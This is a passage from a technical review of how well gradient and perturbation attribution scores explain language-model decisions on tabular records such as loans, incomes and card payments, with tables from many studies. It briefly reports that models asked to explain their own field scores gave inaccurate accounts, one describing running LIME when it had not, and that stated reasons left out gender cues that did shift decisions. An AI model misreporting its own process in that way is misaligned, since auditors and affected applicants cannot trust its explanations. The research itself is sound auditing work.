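| Integrated gradients | 0.504 / 0.864 | 0.458 / 0.499 | 0.601 / 0.366 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 / 0.768 | 0.461 / 0.507 | 0.619 / 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 / 0.919 | 0.454 / 0.520 | 0.593 / 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.427 / 0.779 | 0.365 / 0.499 | 0.510 / 0.377 |

Every method beats random scores on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM has the highest average for all three models, while the older gradient methods do no better than random scores on Mistral. The true-or-false questions are the task most like a decision about a table row, and on them the older gradient methods beat random scores on comprehensiveness with the two smaller models but not with the 70-billion-parameter one.

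Grad-ELLM's lead is less secure than it looks from the averages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lead comes entirely from the true-or-false questions, and without them three other methods have higher averages. Huang and Chan also tried several numbers of layers for Grad-ELLM to combine on each model and dataset and kept the number that did best on these same measures, while the other methods mostly ran with default settings. Grad-ELLM is fast, though, at 0.3 seconds per review on Llama 3.1 8B compared with 6.5 for integrated gradients.

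The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the input is still artificial. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a prompt in which half the embeddings are zero is not text.

### Retraining without the top features

Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers rank the features by their average attribution score across many rows. They replace each top feature with its average value in both the training and test data, train a new model and measure its accuracy. A steep drop in accuracy counts in favor of the attribution method.

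But the new model differs from the one under audit. Suppose a loan model relies on income, and job title predicts repayment almost as well. A new model trained without income would learn to use job title and lose little accuracy, so an attribution that correctly identified income as important would get a poor result.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) reports a result of this kind for small conventional networks. On Adult Income, a standard table of personal and employment data, accuracy rose from 81.5% to about 82% after the top 5% or 10% of features were removed, for four of the five attribution methods. Katakam's explanation is that the new networks switched to correlated features.

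The test also barely distinguished the methods. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 on Adult Income and from 0.374 to 0.383 on a table of credit card defaults. Integrated gradients came first on one table and fourth on the other. The experiment took 200 rounds of retraining, which is feasible for small networks, but an auditor of a commercial language model would rarely have the training data or the budget to do the same.

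### Randomizing the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attributions depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the attributions before and after. If the attributions stay the same, they can't be explaining anything the model learned. They also compared the attributions for a model trained on the real labels with those for a model that had memorized shuffled labels.

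Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at certain units, gave almost the same picture no matter how many layers were randomized, and its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the scores soon lost any relation to the original signs, but the sizes still traced the outline of the object, partly because both methods multiply by the input.

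Two replications on text classifiers in 2021 reached opposite conclusions. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Once the output layer was random, the integrated gradients scores typically had about zero similarity to the original scores.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, randomized only the layers on top of four pretrained BERT-type models. They took the top quarter of tokens from each of two models and measured overlap as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%.

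| Method | Trained model and randomized model | Two models trained from different random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 69% | 68% |
| SmoothGrad | 64% | 67% |
| Integrated gradients | 50% | 56% |
| SHAP | 29% | 65% |

By this measure, the gradient's top tokens were as similar between a trained and a randomized model as between two trained ones. The treatment of signs may explain much of the conflict. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up signed values for each token, while Zafar and colleagues used the length of the vector, which has no sign. A random output layer can reverse whether a token counts for or against an answer. But it leaves the pretrained layers beneath it intact, and these may largely determine which tokens the output is sensitive to. Gradient norms in Pando have no sign either, so the same effect may be another reason fields such as price score high in models that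 don't use them.

The overlap is not always high. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same kind of partial randomization and found an overlap of 12% to 28% between trained and randomized models, compared with 33% to 56% between trained ones. All three studies used classifiers built on pretrained text encoders, so they don't show how the test would turn out for a model that generates its answer.

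A method can fail the test even if it uses the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the outcome can also depend on the task and on whether researchers discard the signs of the scores. Passing also proves little, and Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the model's weights would pass, because its scores would change completely when the weights changed.

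### Biases that deletion tests miss

Kamp and colleagues also used their random-sequence experiment, discussed earlier, to test the deletion measures. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on three sets of random sequences and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. Because the labels were random too, the top-ranked tokens should have been spread evenly.

The table shows how far the top-ranked positions are from an even spread, where 0 is perfectly even and 1 is the maximum distance. Integrated gradients here include the usual multiplication by the input.

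| Sequences | BERT, plain gradient | BERT, integrated gradients | ModernBERT, plain gradient | ModernBERT, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and periods | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Periods and commas | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Distinct punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position bias of the six methods in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was ModernBERT on distinct punctuation marks, where plain gradients instead strongly favored particular marks. Their distance from an even spread over marks was 0.56, compared with 0.21 for integrated gradients.

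Some of this bias may reflect the networks' real sensitivity, since a network trained on random labels could still depend slightly on the first token. But the methods gave different results for the same networks, so the networks alone can't account for all of it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not detect any of it. On the punctuation sequences, both were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, because the networks had learned nothing useful and their predictions hardly changed whichever tokens were removed. A sufficiency of zero is normally excellent and a comprehensiveness of zero very poor, but here both reflected the networks' failure to learn, not the quality of the explanations.

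Kamp and colleagues then trained the same two models to recognize statements about causes, a task they learned almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, and either all of them stated a cause or none did. The sentences appeared in all six possible orders. Attributions for BERT still leaned slightly toward the last sentence.

### When methods agree

An auditor might run several attribution methods and trust the fields they agree on. However, related methods can share an error. As we saw, if the rule is "used or at least 30 mpg", the gradient is zero for both fields of a used car that gets 35 mpg. Gradient × input is also zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the input.

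Disagreement between attribution methods can suggest which one is biased. In the random-sequence experiment, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the other methods was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset. But the other methods were biased too, so their agreement did not necessarily make them right.

Deletion tests may not show which attribution method to trust, because methods that give different explanations can get nearly the same result. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method, on networks that plan vehicle routes. Perturbing the point on the map that each method scored highest changed the next step about half the time, and the three rates were within 0.02 of each other. Yet the methods highlighted different kinds of information about the points.

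Agreement with human annotations is no substitute for these tests. Basu and Chakraborty compared their win rates with how well the top tokens matched words that annotators had marked as reasons. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models they checked.

### Synthetic tables with known attributions

Researchers can also generate a table from a formula and compare the scores with each feature's contribution to that formula. Katakam did this for conventional neural networks, so the results do not directly apply to language models. Each table had 20 features, of which five or six affected the label.

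AGOP-IxG, the method Katakam proposes, filters the gradient before multiplying it by the input. It first computes the gradient g_i for each of the n training rows and averages their outer products:

M = (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ.

The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the network is most sensitive across the table. AGOP-IxG drops those with eigenvalues of 1% of the largest or less, which leaves a matrix M_K. The score of feature j for a row x with gradient g is then

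|(x_j − x̄_j)(g M_K)_j|,

where x̄_j is the feature's average. Katakam rescales each row's scores to add up to 1. The linear table uses weighted sums of five features, and the interaction table mostly uses products of features. "Noise" means features that should score zero.

| Method | Linear: share of true top five found | Linear: score on noise | Interaction: score on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.066 | 0.402 |
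| LIME | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.629 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.685 | 0.245 | 0.526 |
| Gradient × input | 0.643 | 0.299 | 0.536 |

AGOP-IxG puts the least weight on noise, but 40% of its total score on the interaction table still goes to features that should get none. It is hundreds of times faster than SHAP.

These known attributions describe the formula, but the network may work differently. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the labels depend on features A and B, but the network relies on C and D because they are correlated with A and B. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then count as wrong. *OpenXAI* avoids this problem by generating independent features.

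Katakam's networks may have departed from the formula for other reasons. On two of the three tables, they fit every training label, including labels altered by random noise, so they may have used irrelevant features to memorize some rows. A method that gives those features some weight could be correct about the network. Katakam also compares attributions for one class's logit with the formula for that class, but training determines only the differences between logits. The AGOP-IxG filter could bring the scores closer to the formula by removing from them some of what the network does.

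### Which tests bear on causal relevance?

Replacing a field's value measures causal relevance directly, so it can show whether a high attribution score for income is right even when nobody knows the rule. Deleting the field is weaker evidence, because the model may be reacting to the missing field. Deletion is more convincing if removing the highlighted fields affects the model more than removing random ones, and if replacement gives a similar result. Basu and Chakraborty found both for attention weights in Qwen 2.5 on the sentence-pair task, where the win rate was 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement.

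Randomizing the weights detects only gross failures, such as a method that would produce the same scores whatever the model had learned. A method could pass this test and still rank price above mpg in a model that uses only mpg. Comparing methods can also miss errors, since all of them may overlook the same field. ROAR provides little evidence about the model under audit because it measures the accuracy of a retrained model.

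For a table with ten fields, replacing field values and rerunning the model is often practical. If an auditor tries 20 replacement values for each field in 50 rows, the test takes 10,000 runs. The auditor can then check whether the fields with the highest scores are also the ones whose replacement most often changes the answer.

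## What has been found on real tables, where the rule is unknown?

The seven studies below examine language models that decide from real records of loans, incomes, illnesses and card payments. They explain the decisions by removing or replacing fields, or by asking the models to explain them. None reports scores that it identifies as gradients, so the studies do not directly test gradient scores on such records, but they do show what can go wrong with any attribution score on them.

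### A loan number with a large score

Azime and colleagues tested open language models on loan tables from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and tried to find out which parts of an application the models relied on. On the Ghanaian and German tables, no field stood out consistently. On the US table, most decisions seemed to depend on Loan_ID, an application number (such as "LP002101") that a loan officer would ignore.

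The scores come from Captum, which offers both gradient and perturbation methods. The appendix does not name the algorithm, but it describes replacing parts of the input with values from the test set while assuming a particular output. That sounds like perturbation, which means changing the input and running the model again. Azime and colleagues show the scores for only two US applicants and call the results inconclusive.

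The models may really use the number. The table is public, so a model may have seen its rows and their outcomes during training, and Loan_ID is the only field that identifies a row. But models that remembered the outcomes should have been very accurate, and none beat a simple logistic regression when the rows were in the default format. A model might also treat the number as a quantity and favor higher or lower values.

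The score may also reflect how the field is written. "LP002101" is an unusual string that probably takes several tokens, and it comes second in the row, after the applicant's gender. When gradient norms are summed, the number of tokens alone could produce a high score, as it may have for price in Pando. This explanation is less convincing if Azime and colleagues replaced one whole loan number with another, because the new number would have the same format and position. If they replaced single tokens, some of the resulting numbers may have been malformed.

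The loan number could also affect the model's confidence without affecting its decisions. Azime and colleagues report that models without examples in the prompt often approved or rejected everyone. No field can change the decisions of a model that approves everyone, but a different loan number can still make "Y" slightly more or less likely. If the other fields have even less effect, Loan_ID will stand out in the attributions.

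The resampling test could settle this. An auditor would take a few hundred applications, replace only the loan number in each with other applicants' numbers, and record the answer and the logit difference Δ. If more than 1% of the replacements flip the answer, Loan_ID is causally relevant by Pando's definition. If Δ moves but the answer never changes, the loan number affects only the model's confidence. If the answer never changes and Δ barely moves, the high score was misleading.

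Two variations of the test would help explain a positive result. Using numbers that have the right format but belong to no applicant would rule out memorized outcomes as the cause, and moving the field to the end of the row would show whether its position matters. The auditor should also redraw income and credit history for comparison, since a shift of 0.3 in Δ is small if redrawing credit history can shift it by 4. Azime and colleagues do not report a test of this kind.

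### Scores from leaving out whole fields

Many perturbation methods estimate Shapley values, which average a field's contribution over all the orders in which the fields could be added to the input. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 20% chance of approval with no fields, 50% with income alone, 30% with debt alone and 90% with both. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 45. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full increase of 70 points.

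Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, adapted this idea to language models that classify table rows. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on two tables. Adult Income has 14 fields, from which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Heart Disease has 13 clinical fields, from which the model predicts a diagnosis. Each row is a string such as "age:50 workclass:private". TabSHAP deletes whole entries such as "age:50" and leaves the instructions unchanged.

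For each subset S of the fields, the method compares the model's class probabilities with those for the full row:

v(S) = 1 − JSD(P_full, P_S) / ln 2.

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions that do not overlap. If the probability of "yes" is 90% with all the fields and 60% with only some of them, v is 0.91.

A row with 14 fields has 16,383 nonempty subsets, so TabSHAP tries only 800 of them. These include the 14 subsets that leave out a single field, and the rest are chosen at random. A field's score is the average of v over the subsets that include the field, minus the average over those that don't.

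Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates the Shapley value. The Shapley value gives each subset size equal weight, but about 82% of random subsets of 14 fields contain between five and nine fields. TabSHAP's scores therefore mostly describe how the model behaves when about half the row is missing.

Like gradient norms, the scores have no sign, because removing a field lowers v whether it counted for or against the answer. Finally, TabSHAP subtracts the lowest score from all the others and rescales them to add up to 1, so the lowest-ranked field always gets 0, even if the model uses it. The other scores can look large even in a row where no field matters much.

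To test the rankings, Chaudhary and colleagues deleted up to ten fields from each row, starting with the highest-scoring one, and tracked the probability of the model's original answer. On both tables, this probability fell faster than when they deleted fields at random or in order of importance to XGBoost, a conventional tree-based model. They show the results as curves and give no numbers in the text.

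This is good evidence that TabSHAP finds the fields whose absence affects the model, but the test deletes fields just as the scoring method does. As we saw earlier, removing income can change a model's output even if the amount has no effect. XGBoost's ranking is also an easy baseline to beat, since it describes a different model. Chaudhary and colleagues did not compare TabSHAP with gradient scores, which would have required one backward pass per row instead of 800 forward passes.

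The language model's and XGBoost's overall rankings of the fields in Adult Income had a correlation of about 0.65. Capital gains and marital status influenced both models, but the language model gave more weight to occupation and education, while XGBoost gave more to fields such as weekly working hours. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the language model draws on its existing associations with the words. They tested only one language model, so others may behave differently.

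### Do models know which fields they use?

Asking a model how much each field matters takes much less computation than running it hundreds of times. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) checked such answers against SHAP values for four open models on three financial tables, which covered company bankruptcies, loan repayment and the renewal of securities licenses in Hong Kong. The models received no training examples and wrote their predictions as probabilities.

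This version of SHAP replaces a field with typical values from the table instead of deleting it. Explaining a row with 21 fields takes about 440 runs of the model, so explaining 250 rows takes about 110,000. Gradients would take less computation, but a model that writes "0.85" doesn't have one "yes" logit and one "no" logit to subtract, so a researcher would first have to choose another output to differentiate.

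The researchers also gave each model the name of a field and asked whether that field's impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared the answer with the correlation between the field's values and its SHAP values, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. The table shows how often the two agreed, averaged over the three financial tables. Random guesses would agree a third of the time.

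| Model | Answer only | Answer with a short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

Gemma did best, but even with an explanation it was wrong about more than 40% of fields. Mistakes were common for the most important fields too. For example, Qwen answered "positive" for its most important bankruptcy field, although higher values lowered the risk it predicted.

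The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. The model is asked how a field will affect "the classification task", which could reasonably mean how the field relates to bankruptcy in the real world. An answer that is correct in that sense need not describe the model's own predictions. The correlation can also miss a field whose low and high values both raise the risk.

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, made a similar comparison on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. Three language models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, and for two of them the SHAP values showed the same effect. For the third, Gemma-2-9B, the SHAP values showed that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. This study and the earlier loan study use the same public table and two of the same models,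 so their results are not independent.

Li, Xu and Li (2025) found even less consistent agreement across 15 tables in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*. They had nine language models make predictions from tables on income, credit, heart disease, diabetes and other subjects. They removed one column at a time, ranked the columns by how much accuracy fell, and correlated that ranking with the model's own. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

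On Adult Income, the correlation ranged from −0.54 for Mistral-7B to 0.55 for Gemma-4B. On a diabetes table, it was 0.95 for a DeepSeek model and −0.10 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet GPT-4.1-mini's own ranking of the diabetes fields had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly each field was associated with the disease in the data. The model was asked for an order of importance "for predicting the target variable", and it seems to have done that, ranking the fields by how well they predict diabetes.

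Accuracy is an indirect measure of what a model uses. If removing the applicant's sex turns ten correct answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy stays the same even though 20 decisions have changed. The ranking can also be mostly noise. For GPT-4.1-mini on Adult Income, the drops in accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across fields, so the model's correlation of −0.02 is weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

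### High scores and changes that flip the answer

It is fairer to ask a model about a decision it is making. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) did so in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* for entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. A model might compare a listing for a Nikon D850 camera with one for a Nikon D750. The study covered three language models and ten datasets, mostly of products.

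Along with its answer, each model scored every field and proposed an edit that would reverse the decision. These scores are self-reported, not gradients or measurements. The researchers then checked how many of the edited fields were also among the highest-scoring. Depending on the model and the prompt, the average overlap was between 1% and 45% for whole fields, and at most 5% for individual words.

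A low overlap does not prove that the scores are wrong. As we saw with the rule "used or at least 30 mpg", a field can matter even if changing it alone does not reverse the answer. The proposed edits were also unreliable. When the researchers tried the edits for whole fields, only 63% to 81% reversed the answer.

The scores also did poorly in a more direct test. Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scoring fields in stages and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where a smaller area is better. The area ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own field scores but stayed below 0.1 for two perturbation methods. One of these, LEMON, adapts LIME to pairs of records.

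The other, CERTA, copies values from a third record into one of the two records until the answer flips. If a camera listing stops matching only when its model name changes, the model name gets a high score. CERTA's edits reversed the answer every time, as expected, because the method searches until it finds an edit that does so.

The researchers also asked the models how they had computed their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers consistently described an informal comparison of the two records. GPT-5's answers usually described running LIME, with formulas, although several called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama 3.1 8B's answers described a different procedure from one record to the next. None of the models had used a formal attribution method.

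Even so, the models' scores can be a useful starting point. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method, ELLMER, that uses three different prompts to get a model's list of its most important fields, then runs a perturbation method mainly on those. It was nearly as reliable as testing every field and needed far fewer model runs.

### Swapping values in payment records

The closest match to the resampling test on real records comes from the payment company Visa. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on billions of card transactions. The model detected a rare, undisclosed kind of transaction slightly better than Visa's existing model. To see what the model had learned, they replaced one field in a transaction, kept the rest of the text fixed and measured the change in the predicted probability.

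They did this for two fields, using up to 10,000 transactions for each starting value. One is a product code, an unordered category whose values they disguised with letters. In the training sample, 0.24% of transactions with code Π were positive, compared with 33% for code N and none for code Υ. The other is the amount, which they divided into nine ranges. About 32% of transactions were positive in both the lowest and the highest range.

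The last column below converts the average probabilities into an approximate change in Δ, which here is the positive-class logit minus the negative-class logit.

| Change | Actual class | Average probability before and after | Approximate change in Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Π to N | Positive | 0.412 to 0.837 | +2.0 |
| Code Π to N | Negative | 0.036 to 0.240 | +2.1 |
| Code N to Υ | Positive | 0.753 to 0.191 | −2.6 |
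| Code N to Υ | Negative | 0.167 to 0.012 | −2.8 |
| Lowest amount to highest | Positive | 0.764 to 0.863 | +0.7 |
| Lowest amount to highest | Negative | 0.157 to 0.606 | +2.1 |
| Highest amount to lowest | Positive | 0.674 to 0.533 | −0.6 |
| Highest amount to lowest | Negative | 0.170 to 0.126 | −0.4 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model treats the product code like an entry in a lookup table, adding a fixed amount for each code that reflects how often it was positive in training. The changes in Δ support this, because each swap has about the same effect on both classes. But swapping Π and N moves Δ by only about 2, while a simple lookup would move it by 5.3, the difference between their positive rates on the same scale. Other fields probably account for some of the difference between the two codes.

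This also shows that an arbitrary label can legitimately matter to a model. A model can learn how risky each product code is because the code appears in many transactions, but it can't do the same for a loan number, which belongs to a single application.

By contrast, moving a transaction to a higher amount range raises the predicted probability, although the overall positive rate hardly differs between ranges. Dou and colleagues suggest that the model associated larger amounts with the positive class before fine-tuning, since the best three general-purpose models they tested made the same association without training on the data. But the model could also have learned this from the transactions. Larger payments may tend to come from safer customers, which would keep their overall positive rate average even if they are riskier than smaller payments in otherwise similar transactions.

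The effect of the amount also depends on the rest of the record. For negative transactions, moving the amount from the lowest range to the highest raised the average probability by 45 percentage points, while the reverse move lowered it by only 4. The model may have been reacting to a mismatch, since a payment that otherwise looks small is odd when its amount is in the highest range.

Dou and colleagues warn that swaps can produce unrealistic records like this one. They therefore use the results to measure how the model responds to a field's text, and caution against using them to predict what would happen if the transaction itself were different.

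### When fields move together

Importance can be hard to assign to related fields, such as those in the LendingClub loans. Each loan has a grade from A to G and a sub-grade from A1 to G5. The sub-grade "B3" contains the grade "B", and interest rates usually rise with risk, so all three fields carry much of the same information. AlMarri and colleagues compared the SHAP importance of these fields for the three language models and LightGBM, a tree-based model that they trained on the loans.

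| Field | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |

Sub-grade is the most important field for LightGBM, while grade is the most important for all three language models. This may only mean that the models get the same information from different fields, rather than that they differ on what makes a loan risky.

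A higher interest rate raises LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowers that of the language models. LightGBM learned from loans whose sub-grade already accounts for most of the risk, so the interest rate's remaining effect could go either way. The language models had no training on these loans and may associate high rates with default. AlMarri and colleagues did not test these explanations.

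Their other study also found little agreement between LightGBM's SHAP importances and those of the four language models, with average rank correlations of 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licenses. Related fields may account for part of the disagreement, but the models also differ in how well they predict. The comparison does not show whether the SHAP values are faithful, because two models can reach their decisions in different ways.

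A simplified example shows why a field's "importance" depends on what happens to the other fields. Model A uses only the interest rate, with Δ = 4 − 0.2r, where r is the rate in percent. Model B relies equally on the interest rate and the sub-grade, with Δ = 4 − 0.1r − 0.1t, where t is the typical rate for the applicant's sub-grade. If every real applicant pays the typical rate for their sub-grade, r equals t and the two models give identical answers. Now suppose an applicant has a rate of 10%, and we change either the rate to 25% or the sub-grade to one with a typical rate of 25%.

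| Change | Δ in model A | Δ in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate only | 2 to −1 | 2 to 0.5 |
| Sub-grade only | 2 to 2 | 2 to 0.5 |
| Both | 2 to −1 | 2 to −1 |

Changing one field at a time correctly shows that model A ignores the sub-grade and model B uses both fields. But the test relies on applicants who do not exist, such as one with an excellent sub-grade and a 25% interest rate. Changing either field alone also does not flip model B's answer, although changing both does.

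Gradients have the same limitation because each derivative also holds the other fields fixed. In this example, the slope for the interest rate is −0.2 in model A and −0.1 in model B, even though both models would make the same decision about every real applicant.

One way to keep the rows realistic is to draw the new interest rate only from applicants with the same sub-grade. In this example, those applicants all pay the same rate, so the rate never changes and appears unimportant even in model A, which uses only the interest rate. Another way is to compare applicants with low and high rates and let the sub-grade vary with the rate. Then Δ falls by 3 in both models, and the sub-grade looks as important as the interest rate in model A, even though model A doesn't use the sub-grade.

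Removing one column at a time can understate the importance of related fields in the same way. If a model can infer the risk from either the grade or the sub-grade, its accuracy may hardly change when one is missing, so both would rank low. Li and colleagues note that their method can also remove predefined groups of fields. Removing or swapping related fields together would show how much the model depends on the information they share, but not which of them it uses.

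## What can an auditor conclude from a high or a low score?

Suppose an auditor computes gradient scores for a lender's model on 300 loan applications, and the loan amount has the highest average score and sex the lowest. These scores don't prove that the model relies on the loan amount, that it ignores sex, or that a rejected applicant asked for too much money. Wrongly concluding that the model ignores sex could do the most harm.

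### A high score suggests that the model uses the field

Token count, position and wording can raise a field's score even if the model doesn't use the field. In Pando, a price field that the model didn't use typically scored higher than a color field that it did use. A similar effect may explain the loan number's high score on the US loan table.

High scores are still good evidence. Zhong and colleagues also report the precision and recall with which GPT-5.1 named the fields in Pando's rules. The table gives both as percentages for models without explanations.

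| Information given to GPT-5.1 | Precision, all depths | Recall, all depths | Precision, depth 4 | Recall, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows alone | 69.0 | 59.3 | 50.1 | 27.5 |
| Rows and gradient norms | 84.6 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 39.0 |
| Rows and RelP | 89.6 | 74.2 | 80.8 | 46.2 |

With RelP, about nine in ten of the fields GPT-5.1 named were correct, but it missed a quarter of the fields that mattered, and more than half when the rule had four fields. Some of the missed fields may have had high scores, as horsepower did in the earlier example.

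The chance that a high-scoring field matters also depends on what share of all fields matter. RelP's average AUC of 0.90 is consistent with a cutoff that catches 80% of the fields a model uses and wrongly flags 17% of the others. About a quarter of Pando's fields are in the rule, so a field above this cutoff would have a 61% chance of being in it. If only one field in ten mattered, the chance would be 34%. These figures are for scores from single rows, and averages over many rows should be more reliable.

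False alarms also occur with images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a spurious signal, such as a hospital tag on hand X-rays. They compared each attribution with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For plain gradients on X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for the model that relied on the signal and 0.56 for a model that did not. On dog photographs, it was 0.71 and 0.76 respectively, so the signal stood out slightly more in the model that ignored it.

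### A low score does not clear a protected field

A Pando field that scores below the same cutoff would still have a 7% chance of being in the rule. That risk may be acceptable for the color of a car, but not for the sex of a loan applicant. A field can also have a gradient of zero because another field is enough to produce the same answer.

Real biases may be harder to find than Pando's rules, in which a field usually decides many answers. Arcuschin and colleagues edited résumés to change cues about the candidate's gender, such as pronouns or first names. In five of the seven models they tested, the rate of interview offers was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher with female cues, and the models' stated reasons did not include gender. A field with such a small effect could easily score below several fields that never change an answer.

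A low score can also be correct about the field and still mislead the auditor. Suppose a model approves everyone from the north of a city and rejects everyone from the south. If 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in the north, their approval rates are 80% and 20%. The ethnicity field can still have a gradient of zero, and redrawing its value would never flip an answer, because the model decides by postcode, which acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The postcode would probably score high, but its score would not show that the postcode carries information about ethnicity.

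Removing the direct effect of a protected field may leave much of the disparity in place. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method that measures how many points a candidate's protected attributes add to or subtract from a hiring score. Using these attributions to correct the scores brought the groups' selection rates closer together but did not make them equal, because fields about merit still carried information about the protected attributes.

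The information can also be spread over several fields. Suppose an application does not list sex, but the first name, job, working hours and marital status each hint at it. The model adds up the hints in an internal feature s, which rises by 0.25 for each field that suggests a woman, and

Δ = 1 − 1.5s.

For an applicant with no such hints, Δ is 1. Changing one field lowers it to 0.625 and changing two lowers it to 0.25, so the answer is still "yes". The answer becomes "no" only after three changes. Tests of single fields and pairs would find no flips for this applicant, and each field's score could be unremarkable, even though the four fields together can reverse the decision.

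Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, look for such a feature directly. From texts unrelated to the decision, they compute a direction v in a layer's activations that represents gender. The model's sensitivity to gender for a row x is then

S(x) = ∇f(h) · v,

where h is the activation for that row and f is the output as a function of it. This is also a gradient score, but for a concept instead of a field's tokens. In practice, they shift the activation along v in 11 steps and fit a line to the outputs.

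In a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 German credit profiles, changing the gender field moved the predicted probability of bad credit by less than one percentage point on average, but shifting the model's internal gender direction gave a sensitivity of about five points, to the disadvantage of men. Adding strong indirect cues about gender to the text moved the measured bias toward the internal estimate, which suggests that the internal test had found a real risk.

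The two kinds of test can also disagree about which group a model favors. In a mock trial, all four models tested were 6 to 15 points less likely to convict a defendant described as Black than one described as white. Shifting the internal race direction toward "Black" made all four more likely to convict. Cyberey and colleagues see the contradictory results from different text edits as a weakness of black-box tests. But a model could also respond in opposite ways to a stated race and to indirect cues such as dialect, and an auditor would want to know about both. The result of shifting a direction v also depends on what v contains. Cyberey and colleagues derived the gender direction from sentences full of stereotypes, so it may include traits such as occupation, although they report little effect on other variables in the task.

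### A score is not yet a reason

Suppose income has the highest score for a rejected applicant. The applicant still doesn't know whether the income was too low or how much would have been enough. A gradient norm doesn't show the direction of the effect, a signed gradient shows it only for a small change in income, and neither gives the income at which the decision would change.

Adding signs to attribution scores does not necessarily help a human auditor. In a small study in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), annotators used attributions to judge how far a hate-speech classifier relied on racial bias. Their ratings matched the measured unfairness better when the scores had no sign, even when the underlying attributions were the same. The size of a field's score may be enough to show whether the field matters, but a rejected applicant also needs to know whether it counted for or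 against them.

A field can also be a "reason" for an answer in either of two senses. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the others would preserve the answer. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues measured both for eight models that matched clients with financial advisors. Each client profile had 18 fields, and the models named the three that had influenced them most. To measure sufficiency, the researchers kept one field and replaced the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]".

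The orders of the three named fields by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. In 58% of responses, a field the model had not named was more necessary than at least one it had named, and the figure for sufficiency was also 58%. A lender therefore could not safely copy the named fields into a rejection letter.

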